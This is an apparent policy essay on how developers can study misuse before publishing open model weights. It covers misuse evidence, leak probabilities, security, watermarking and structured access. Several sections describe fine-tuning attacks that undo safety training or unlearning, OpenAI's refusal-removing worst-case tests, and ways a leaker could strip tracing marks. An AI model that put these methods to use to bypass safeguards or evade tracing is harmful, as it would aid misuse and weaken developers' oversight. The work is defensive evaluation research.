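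Researchers with the weights can have the model write fake invoices and test whether accountants would pay them. They can also record what the work required, such as two days of a student's time and $300 of computing. But they can't learn from using the model how many fraudsters would use it.

Total harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. If 20% of fake invoices work and each success costs the victim $1,000, victims lose $20,000 a year from 100 attempts and $20 million from 100,000. Researchers could measure the success rate perfectly and still not know which loss to expect. Middlebury's GPT-2 study had the same limit, since it showed that extremists could use the model but not that any would.

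### A chatbot for under $600

LLaMA could only continue a text, so someone who typed a question might get more questions back. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated 52,000 example instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100 in rented computing.

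Five students on the team compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small, the judges were from the team that built Alpaca, and Alpaca was especially prone to making things up. Still, a university group had turned a raw model into a usable assistant for less than $600, and once it published the training examples, the next group only had to pay for the fine-tuning.

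Meta would have wanted to know this before deciding on a public release. The Stanford team announced its result 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA, but the weights had leaked ten days before the team's announcement.

The team expected misuse in general terms, writing that a public demonstration could make spam, fraud and disinformation easier. It therefore filtered Alpaca's answers and added a hidden statistical pattern to help others recognise the text. It also asked visitors to report worrying behaviour. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the researchers closed the demonstration on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters.

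For about a week, strangers typed whatever they liked into a system that Stanford controlled. The team could in principle have counted the harmful requests, which would have given some evidence of how common they were. Its announcement mentions the poor filters but gives no count.

### What safety training leaves behind

Because fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, researchers with the weights can test what the model can do without it. They can also try to recover dangerous knowledge that the developer trained the model to forget. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for comparing such attacks, describes tampering as increasingly accessible despite dozens of proposed defences.

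Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran one of the larger tests. They used eight published methods to train a small Llama 3 model to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon. They kept eight versions from each method and added one model from another group, for 65 in all. They then tried eleven attacks on the models. Five used only prompts, and six tampered with the model by changing its weights or internal calculations.

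The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives about 25%. After training with the most successful method, it scored 26%, so it seemed to have forgotten nearly everything. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps. One method held the score to 36%, but damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

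A developer that had tested this model only with prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone. The experiment clearly shows that training could recover it, and 16 steps on a small model take very little compute.

Researchers can't think of every prompt that millions of strangers will try, but Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can partly make up for this. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning may therefore give a developer a cautious estimate of what people will later get out of a model with methods nobody has invented yet.

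The researchers checked this with an attack the UK AI Security Institute had developed privately. Only the co-authors connected with the institute knew how it worked, so the others could not prepare for it. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. All 65 derived from a single Llama model, and others may behave differently. The test also measured only knowledge of biology, and a person with the right answers would still have to do the laboratory work.

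### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used the same idea to decide whether to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) noted that developers of recent open models had mostly measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would modify the model first, so OpenAI's researchers made their own harmful versions, which they did not publish.

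They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. First they trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% with little loss of general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible at biology, giving it a web browser, and at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

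The released model scored about zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a model whose weights OpenAI kept private, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others.

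Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. The fine-tuned model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither did o3. But that result is now old. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. So a developer would have to repeat OpenAI's test on each new model.

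OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Both results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

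OpenAI had a stake in the result, although SecureBio, an independent non-profit, helped run some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other open models is biased. They did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They also warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level. OpenAI's size-by-size comparisons of GPT-2 could miss the same kind of gradual increase.

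The study shows what an attacker could do with a lot of money, but not how little money would be enough. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser rather than from teaching the model new biology, so an attacker with less money might still get a good part of that gain.

The study has almost nothing on how often the public would misuse the model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-funded group might make that many attempts in private, for example when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Whether anybody would make 367 attempts depends on how patient they are and what the attack is worth to them, and OpenAI's researchers couldn't learn either from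 gpt-oss.

### What the public did with Stable Diffusion

When 4chan users made pornographic images of celebrities in August 2022, they used the model roughly as it was. People later learned to adapt it to a particular face. The Oxford study *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a later open image model, for generating images of identifiable people. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

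The number of downloads doesn't measure the number of abusive pictures, and some people may have downloaded a variant and never used it. The study also covered only two public websites. But even if the count is rough, the approximately 1,000 researchers in Stability AI's research stage could not have produced that many deepfake variants. They had no reason to make any, and each would have had to make 35 to match the count.

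The research stage also came too early to measure the cost of making these variants. People made many of them with a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on file instead of the whole model. Its inventors published it for language models in 2021, but it caught on for Stable Diffusion only after the public release. If a researcher had reported in August 2022 that adapting the model to a particular face took expensive equipment, the report might have been correct but would have been out of date within months. Evidence on cost therefore tends to become outdated once weights are public, usually because misuse gets cheaper.

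Child sexual abuse material is a harder case because the law prevents most researchers from studying it directly. Making such an image is a crime in Britain, so an ordinary vetted recipient there could not lawfully test whether a model would produce one. A research stage could therefore end with no reports of this misuse because nobody was allowed to test for it.

The best public figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and gets it taken down. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. In December 2025, analysts found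 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some of which users had trained on pictures of known victims.

AI-generated images are still a small share of the total, at 4,586 out of 449,298 in 2025, or about 1%, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But the number is rising fast. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF assessed 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

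These counts measure what analysts found, so the true growth could be faster or slower. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the totals depend partly on where IWF staff look and what the public reports. It also mentions that many more open video models became available in 2025, which probably explains some of the increase.

This misuse can't all be blamed on open weights, let alone on Stable Diffusion. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) describes how X restricted its hosted chatbot Grok after reports that users could make it sexualise pictures of women and children. An offender may use a hosted service, a downloaded model or both, and the finished image often doesn't show which.

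The IWF's evidence shows how far offenders' motives differ from researchers'. A researcher can stop after showing that a safeguard fails and writing it up, but offenders keep going because they want the pictures. Each improvement in AI gave them something new to try. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) quotes an IWF analyst who had read offenders' conversations and said they regarded AI innovations "with delight".

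A few of them also do much more than the rest. According to Euronews (2026), simple material now takes hardly any skill to make, but a small number of well-known, highly skilled makers produce longer, more sophisticated videos. Other users had thanked one of them more than 3,000 times for a single video. If a few people draw so much of the audience, a developer can't estimate the harm from the behaviour of a typical user, let alone from that of a thousand academics.

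### What the public did with LLaMA

Much less is documented about misuse of LLaMA. One known case is the Discord chatbot that produced hate speech. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters for military intelligence. Meta called any use of its models by the Chinese army unauthorised. It is unclear how well the tool worked.

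Nobody seems to have traced the predicted wave of personalised spam to LLaMA. Text carries even fewer signs of its origin than a picture does, and a fraudster could also have used one of the many other models that soon appeared. The predictions may have been wrong, or the harm may have occurred without investigators being able to attribute it.

For all of these harms, somebody had thought of the general category before the research stage ended. Estimates of scale were another matter.

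| Public misuse | Had anyone foreseen it before or during the research stage? | Had anyone foreseen its scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real adults (Stable Diffusion) | Yes; OpenAI already restricted images of public figures in DALL-E 2 | Apparently not |
| Child sexual abuse images (Stable Diffusion and other image models) | In general terms; the licence of 22 August 2022 banned using the model to exploit or harm minors | Not at that stage; IWF began publishing warnings in 2023 |
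| Hate speech (LLaMA) | Yes; Meta had found toxic text easy to produce with OPT-175B | Unknown; nobody seems to have counted |
| Spam and fraud (LLaMA) | Yes, widely | Some predicted a wave that nobody has clearly documented |
| Military use (LLaMA) | Yes; Meta's licence for OPT-175B had banned it | Apparently not |

A ban in a licence is weak evidence that the developer expected that misuse, since lawyers list every abuse they can think of. The developer can't tell from the list which banned uses will attract a few people and which will attract thousands.

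The forecasts also seem to have overestimated some kinds of misuse and underestimated others. Warnings about LLaMA and spam were stronger than the evidence supported, while a large supply of ready-made models for sexual deepfakes emerged. A developer therefore can't correct for poor forecasts by always assuming that misuse will be, say, ten times worse than researchers expect.

The IWF predicted misuse better than most. In July 2024 it warned that advances in AI would rapidly increase the scale and severity of abuse imagery, and its count of videos rose sharply the following year. Its analysts, who understood the offenders rather than the model, could watch what offenders made and discussed. Such evidence helps estimate how often misuse will occur.

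### Who should get the weights first

A developer could therefore learn more by choosing recipients who know about a particular harm. When Meta screened applicants for OPT-175B, it favoured people who were good at research in general and let them pick their own subjects.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave four outside organisations early access to its open model Inkling and assigned each a field. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The testers did not find that Inkling added meaningful risk beyond existing open models. The four organisations probably covered more of the possible misuse than hundreds of researchers who chose their own topics, but they could still have missed anything outside their assignments.

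Experts on a particular crime are especially valuable. A fraud investigator knows which step of a scam takes the most time, and can therefore judge whether a model that writes better messages would help scammers at all. Experts on child abuse imagery also need legal permission to test models. The Internet Watch Foundation has welcomed a British government measure that lets designated bodies such as itself do this, so a future research stage could include tests that ordinary recipients can't lawfully do.

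People from the groups most likely to suffer can point out harms that engineers overlook. Stability AI's optional filter removed unwanted pictures, but for a woman whose former partner has 30 photographs of her, the main danger is that he could make the model reproduce her face. Someone who supports victims of such abuse would probably raise this in the first meeting. She might not need the weights herself if a technical tester tries what she suggests.

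Skilled attackers are useful for a different reason. A safeguard that withstands gentle testing by academics may fail within an hour against a professional attacker. Che and colleagues' arrangement with the UK institute is worth copying, because a developer that knows the attack in advance may train the model to resist it and learn little about the next one.

A developer that recruits only experts will misjudge how much effort misuse would take the public. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) recommends testing people with different skills and resources, such as by comparing expert prompt writers with non-experts. If an expert needs two hours for a harmful task and a beginner needs three, nearly anyone can do it, but if the beginner fails after two weeks, only a small part of the public can. Whether beginners can do the task could affect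 the eventual number of attempts more than any improvement in what the expert can do. Wallace and colleagues had a version of this problem, because assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

Even well-chosen researchers lack the motives of people who would misuse a model. A real stalker may spend months on a single victim, while a tester might play one for only a week. Thinking Machines seems to accept this limit. It wants to give the public monitored access to a powerful model before releasing the weights, so that it can see what patterns of misuse appear.

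### Who should choose them

A developer that picks its own testers can easily end up with people it likes. This may happen innocently, if it asks researchers its staff know from conferences. Scientists at lesser-known institutions then never hear about the offer, or lose out to applicants with longer publication lists. The researchers who are chosen may fear losing their place if they publish unwelcome results.

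For evidence on misuse, this fear matters more than the unfairness. Suppose ten groups test a model, and the two that find something alarming write it up cautiously or wait until after the release. The developer would then see eight reassuring reports and at most two vague ones, and might interpret that as a good result.

One remedy is the neutral "staged release board" from Bommasani and colleagues' *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. In 2022, Percy Liang and three colleagues described a review board in more detail in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. In their proposal, a developer announces which models are available and which research it considers most important. Researchers apply with a plan that states what access they need and how they would handle the risks. The board reviews each plan and makes a recommendation to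 the developer, who makes the final decision.

This would make favouritism harder, since a developer would have to overrule the board to keep out a critic. But the developer still sets the research priorities and has the last word, so it could leave an embarrassing subject off the list or reject an applicant on security grounds.

A board may also have favourites. If its members are professors at famous universities, they may prefer applicants from similar universities because they recognise their names. A small institute may also lack the secure computers that a careful board would require, so even a fair security rule could exclude the same people as favouritism would. The board could reserve some places for applicants without a track record, or pay for their equipment, but this would need funding. If the money came from the developers, applicants might reasonably doubt that the board was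 neutral.

Speed is another difficulty. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, and a committee could easily take that long to start work. A standing board that approves testers in advance could move faster, but it would have to choose them before anyone knew what the model could do. It might have approved mostly biologists when the developer needed experts on fraud.

Neither proposal fully removes the fear of losing access. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for extending or withdrawing access, and suggest that governments consider how to help people who lose it. Published criteria would help a researcher who loses a licence halfway through a project. Recipients of weights, though, already have the files, and stand to lose an invitation to test the next model. To protect them, a board overseeing the release would also have to choose the testers for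 later models, preferably for several developers, so that a group that reported problems with one model could still expect to receive the next.

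## How likely is a leak, and what lowers the odds?

Each person who joins a research stage is one more person who could leak the weights. Suppose each of n recipients leaks during the stage with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A leak can be likely even when a developer is right to trust each recipient. If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 10 recipients, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For the 4,000 researchers to whom Meta reportedly released LLaMA, it would be 98%.

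A longer stage also gives people more time to leak the weights. If each of n recipients leaks at a constant rate of λ per week, the average wait until the first leak is 1/(nλ) weeks. At a rate of 0.0001 per week, the average wait is 10 weeks with 1,000 recipients and 100 weeks with 100. The chance of getting through t weeks without a leak is e^(−nλt). At that rate, a six-month stage like GPT-SW3's would have a 77% chance of ending without a leak with 100 recipients, but only a 7% chance with 1,000.

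### What the formulas assume

n should count the people who can copy the files, who may far outnumber the organisations the developer approved. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the security chief of another company, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". If p is 0.1%, the chance of a leak is 4% with 40 people and 86% with 2,000.

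Even Lindner's count may have left out a developer's own contractors, who also belong in n. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members of a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement, partly by using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They could only use the hosted model and did not get its weights.

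Recipients probably don't act independently either, because an exciting model tempts all of them at once. Suppose p, each recipient's chance of leaking the weights, is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, depending on how exciting the model is. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients falls from 63% to 47%. If the model is exciting, however, the chance is 85%.

The assumption of a constant leak rate is also doubtful. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA both leaked about a week after researchers first got access, when public interest was high. If leaks tend to come early, the risk is higher than the formula gives in the first week of a stage, and lower once a month has passed without a leak.

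### Why past leaks do not give the rate

About 1,000 researchers had access to Stable Diffusion for roughly a week before it leaked, which is a rate of about 0.001 leaks per recipient per week. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single leak, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00003 to 0.004.

OPT-175B's release suggests a lower leak rate. Meta had approved 668 entities for access by late July 2022, and no leak seems to have surfaced by the following March. Counting each entity as one recipient, there were about 21,000 recipient-weeks without a known leak. By the rule of three, the rate was probably below 0.00014 leaks per recipient-week, about a seventh of the estimate from Stable Diffusion. Both figures could be right, since Stable Diffusion could run on a gaming computer and hardly anyone could run OPT-175B at home.

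The known cases are also a biased sample, because reporters write about leaks but few people record a research stage that ended without one. Developers often don't publish how many people had the files, either. The rate of 0.0001 is therefore only an illustration, and a developer should try several rates to see whether its plan still works at the high ones.

### More recipients, less time

More recipients can test a model in more languages and for more kinds of misuse, but they also make an early leak more likely. If each recipient leaks at a constant rate λ, the average total use by n recipients before the first leak is n × 1/(nλ) = 1/λ. In the example, this is 10,000 recipient-weeks regardless of the number of recipients, so the first leak comes after an average of ten weeks with 1,000 people or about two years with 100.

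Whether 100 or 1,000 recipients is better depends on how long the research takes. Many people can look for ways around a safeguard at the same time, and they may need only days. But adding 900 recipients who work on other things won't shorten a 12-week study of how readers respond to a model's propaganda. With 100 recipients, such a study would finish before any leak 89% of the time, compared with 30% for 1,000. If a leak came first, the developer could no longer withhold the weights in response to the results.

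### Fewer people, admitted in waves

Cutting the number of recipients from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of a leak from 63% to 10% if p stays at 0.1%. To get the same result with 1,000 recipients, the developer would have to make each of them ten times less likely to leak.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting the weights of leading AI models. They disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some argued strongly for a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND describes five levels of security, and at the third, the first meant to stop insiders, only 20 people may copy the weights. Everyone who downloads a model in a research stage can copy it, so Stability AI exceeded that limit about fiftyfold.

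A developer that needs many recipients can lower the chance of a leak by admitting them in waves. If 1,000 people all receive the weights at the start of a 12-week stage, the chance of a leak is 70% at the rate of 0.0001 per person per week. If 50 people start, another 150 join after four weeks and the other 800 join after eight, the chance falls to 39%. Over the first eight weeks of that schedule, it is about 10%.

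Most recipients get only four weeks with the weights, so the first group has to do the slow studies. But if the first 50 people find something alarming, the developer can stop before sending the weights to the other 950.

### Security where recipients keep the weights

Some leaks are accidental. UK Biobank gives approved researchers health data from volunteers. In March 2026, after The Guardian reported that researchers had unintentionally put participant data online while sharing their code, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, wrote to participants. He said there was no evidence that anyone had identified a participant against their will. *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, says that UK Biobank sent many legal notices to have material taken down and that some of it was still available. It also claims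 that UK Biobank admits it doesn't know who its users are.

A researcher is less likely to accidentally upload a huge model than a table of data, but might leave the model on a shared server or publish a working download link. RAND lists forgotten and badly protected copies among the ways an organisation can lose its weights. Its examples from other fields include an unencrypted memory stick, containing details of security patrols, that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street.

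A developer can make basic security a condition of access, and RAND's second security level would be a reasonable start. It requires an organisation to keep weights on servers rather than laptops, encrypt them, log who uses them, and either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. These rules mostly help against carelessness and ordinary hackers, and RAND states that this level does not cover threats from insiders.

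The third level does, but it is hard to reconcile with handing out weights. Even authorised users may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Outside services may not have access either. RAND acknowledges that much existing software, including popular tools for studying a model's internals, needs the full access that this level forbids. Researchers often ask for weights so that they can use such tools. At the fourth level, RAND rules out all third-party access.

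One of RAND's options would let people work with the weights as they like, on a computer with its external connections disabled and no electronic devices allowed in or out of the room. RAND considers this promising but expensive and difficult to scale. A national laboratory might manage it, but most university departments probably couldn't. The other main option is to keep the weights on the provider's computers.

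RAND also recommends the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Checking a dozen recipients against such a standard is feasible, but checking 1,000 would take longer than most research stages last.

Small models are harder to protect because they are easier to copy unnoticed. RAND assumes that leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect. A model with 13 billion parameters, like the second-smallest LLaMA, takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. RAND warns that a thief may need only four bits per parameter for decent performance, which would shrink the model to 6.5 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), weights are easier to protect than technical know-how because an organisation can centralise them on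 secured servers, while know-how sits in documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer gives up that advantage when it sends the weights to hundreds of recipients.

### Contracts and penalties

A contract can require recipients to name everyone with access, report a lost copy and delete the weights when the stage ends. It can also set a penalty for leaking, but how well that deters a leaker depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the penalty is $100,000, the developer has a 5% chance of identifying the leaker and a court enforces the contract half the time, the leaker's expected cost is only $2,500.

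*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) observes that no precedent establishes whether licences for language models are enforceable. A university with money and a reputation to lose will probably take the contract seriously anyway, but a student who expects to leave next month may not. The developer can also refuse to give a leaker its next model without going to court, though it must know who leaked.

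RAND recommends telling employees that their organisation will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, even through negligence. Having employees sign a statement acknowledging this appears to improve compliance. A developer could also ask recipients of its weights to sign one.

Threats of punishment work less well on people who think leaking is right. RAND describes how a foreign agency might approach an employee who wants more transparency, pretend to share that goal and ask for help. Many researchers who apply for weights favour open models, so an agency could try this on many of them.

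### Tracing a copy to a recipient

The simplest way to trace a leak is to give each recipient a personal download link. Whoever leaked LLaMA left their link in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine described it as a unique identifier meant specifically for tracking down leakers, but noted that Meta seemed to have taken no action in the following days. The identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file is somewhat better than a link because it stays with the weights until someone removes it.

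A developer can make a mark harder to remove by building it into the model's behaviour, for example by training each copy to respond to a secret prompt with its recipient's number. If a copy appears online, the developer enters the prompt and reads the number. But training a separate copy for each recipient would be expensive. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) proposes training a single generator that turns text containing the secret prompt and a user's identity into changes to the weights. The developer can then mark hundreds or thousands of copies without training each one.

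Mistral's chief executive said the copy of its model that leaked as "miqu" was watermarked, according to VentureBeat. It is unclear whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer whose employee leaked the model.

### Whether the marks survive

A leaker who suspects a mark can fine-tune the model, compress it, or merge its weights with another model's before posting it. Recent papers test marks against all of these changes, though usually the inventors of a method test it themselves.

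*CTCC* (2025) hides a mark in a model that depends on how several turns of a conversation relate to each other. To test the mark, the researchers fine-tuned marked models on 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples, merged them with other models, and pruned them by 10% and 20%, which means deleting the less important parts. The paper reports that its mark resists merging better than rival methods. One rival, ProFlingo, withstood merging and fine-tuning better than pruning. A leaker may therefore need to find only one kind of change that a mark can't withstand.

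*EverTracer* (2025) instead trains the model to memorise certain texts. The developer later checks whether a suspect model assigns those texts unusually high probabilities. The paper claims robust results but acknowledges that its tests of pruning and merging were limited, and it left tests against tools built to erase such marks for later. The check needs the probability of each word, which a hosted service may hide. If the weights are posted online, the developer can download them and run the check itself.

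Claims that a mark survives merging can mean very different things, depending on how much the marked model is diluted. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) gives the other model at most 0.4 times the weight of the marked one. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) also tests mixtures in which the marked model contributes only 10%. Someone who wants to keep a stolen model's abilities probably won't dilute it that much, so the milder test in the 2025 paper may be closer to what a leaker would do.

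The strongest recent claims concern fingerprints that nobody has to insert. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model from how its internal calculations develop from layer to layer. The paper reports that this works after fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging, and against attacks designed to defeat it. However, a survey, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), describes fingerprints taken directly from the weights as typically weak against merging unless their designers allow for it.

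A natural fingerprint is the same in every recipient's copy. It could help Meta prove that somebody's renamed model was LLaMA, but not show which of 4,000 researchers had leaked it. Identifying the leaker requires a different mark in each copy, but two recipients can then compare their copies to find the marks and average the weights to blur both. A single leaker may also find a mark by experimenting. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that produced the rest of a hidden fingerprint after receiving only its first word fragment.

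Tracing can also point to the wrong person. Suppose a damaged mark has a 0.1% chance of matching any given innocent recipient. If the developer compares it with 1,000 such recipients, the same calculation used for leaks gives a 63% chance of at least one false match. Even a correct match shows only whose copy leaked. A colleague may have taken it, or a hacker may have broken into the recipient's server.

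### Deterring a leak and finding its source

A mark can deter people from leaking the weights only if they know about it beforehand, expect it to survive and fear what happens if the developer identifies them. Keeping the mark secret gives up that deterrence but may catch someone who would have removed a mark they knew about. A developer can combine deterrence and detection by announcing that every copy has a mark without explaining how it works.

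Finding the source of a leak does not bring back the copies, but it can help the developer close a security hole, refuse the leaker access to the next model, or show other recipients that the threat was serious. After LLaMA leaked, the public saw no such consequence, which probably made Meta's personal links less of a deterrent to future recipients.

Deterrence also works only on deliberate leaks. Suppose half the risk comes from people who leak on purpose and half from accidents and break-ins. If marks and penalties stop half of the deliberate leaks, p falls from 0.1% to 0.075%, and the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients falls from 63% to 53%. Admitting 750 people instead of 1,000 would reduce the chance by the same amount.

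## Can the first users study a model without holding its weights?

A developer can keep the model on its own computers, let early users work with it there, and decide later whether to publish the weights. Those users cannot leak the weights because they never receive them, although hackers or the developer's own staff could still copy the files.

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named this approach and explained the reasoning for it. The developer lets people use a model but limits what they can do with it, and prevents them from getting around the limits by modifying or copying it. This is possible because people can use a model without having the file that contains its weights. NTIA later used "structured access" more broadly, to include sending the weights to vetted researchers.

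Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same control by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so people either couldn't use it or found substitute code online and could use all of it. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access either, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and anyone could modify them.

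How much researchers can learn without the weights depends on what the host lets them do.

### Sending prompts

In the simplest arrangement, researchers send prompts and read the answers, usually through an API, which lets a program send thousands of requests automatically. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that prompting was enough for many evaluations then in use, though a model fine-tuned for the purpose was preferable. Researchers can use prompts to measure how persuasive a model's propaganda is, for example, without needing hardware that can run the model.

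The public version of a model can mislead evaluators, because a model that gives no useful answer may be unable to help or may just be refusing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that hosts offer evaluators a version without safety training and let them switch off the filters around it.

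A host can also show the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A researcher who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but only for answers they think to check.

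The host can record every prompt and close any account. These powers help prevent misuse but make misuse harder to study, since a researcher who requests 500 phishing emails looks just like a phisher. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends legal protection for good-faith research and fast appeals for researchers penalized by a provider's moderation. In Che and colleagues' study, the UK AI Security Institute tested a model with a secret attack. Logging makes such tests harder because a host that reads the logs can learn how the attack works.

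Prompts reveal only the behaviour they trigger. Charnock and colleagues note that nobody can try more than a tiny part of the possible inputs, and that prompting has been unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. The host may also replace the model halfway through a study, whereas someone who has the weights can repeat an experiment years later. Bucknall and Trager ask hosts to keep old versions available, and *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) observes that older models often disappear after newer ones come out.

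Hosting a model also doesn't stop others from copying some of its abilities. The Stanford team, for example, trained Alpaca on examples generated by a hosted OpenAI model. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of requests per user, but a limit low enough to prevent this copying would also hinder large evaluations.

### Fine-tuning through the host

Hosted fine-tuning lets researchers study a modified model without receiving its weights or the original model's. The researchers upload training examples, the host trains a copy of the model on them, and the researchers then send prompts to that copy.

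Fine-tuning access is especially relevant to a developer that plans to publish the weights, because future users will also be able to fine-tune the model and may recover dangerous knowledge that prompting doesn't reveal, as in Che and colleagues' test. Bucknall and Trager also want hosts to explain how their fine-tuning works, so that researchers can interpret the results.

The host can inspect the training data, reject it, or delete the resulting model. If Stable Diffusion had first been available only through such a service, the host might have noticed someone uploading 30 photographs of the same woman. The host would have seen this kind of misuse less clearly from prompts alone, because the harm depends on adapting the model.

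Shevlane imagined the developer approving each modification to the model on safety and ethical grounds. But to study what hostile fine-tuning can do, a researcher has to upload hostile data, which a cautious host would reject. Charnock and colleagues therefore list unfiltered fine-tuning among the forms of deeper access. A host can offer it only to vetted evaluators and keep the filter for everyone else.

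Kembery and colleagues recommend developing services like this because they support many uses but remain reversible. That reversibility also means researchers can't keep the model they made or merge it with another one. They can use only the training methods the host supports, while a person with the weights can try anything their hardware allows.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them, such as one that appears when the model makes a false statement. They can then change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. If it does, that is better evidence that the pattern matters than a correlation alone. Bucknall and Trager found that research into how models work often requires both reading and changing their internals.

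Shevlane proposes two ways to let researchers study a model without giving them its weights. Researchers could send the host a program that analyses the model, and the host would run it and return the results. The host can check the program first, but researchers who need one result before they can design the next test may spend most of their time waiting. Alternatively, approved researchers could log in through a special account to inspect the model directly, after promising not to share anything that would help someone copy it.

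Deeper access gives outsiders more to copy. According to Charnock and colleagues, even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and activations and training signals could help someone reconstruct parts of its weights. If the host closes a researcher's account, the researcher still has whatever they already recorded.

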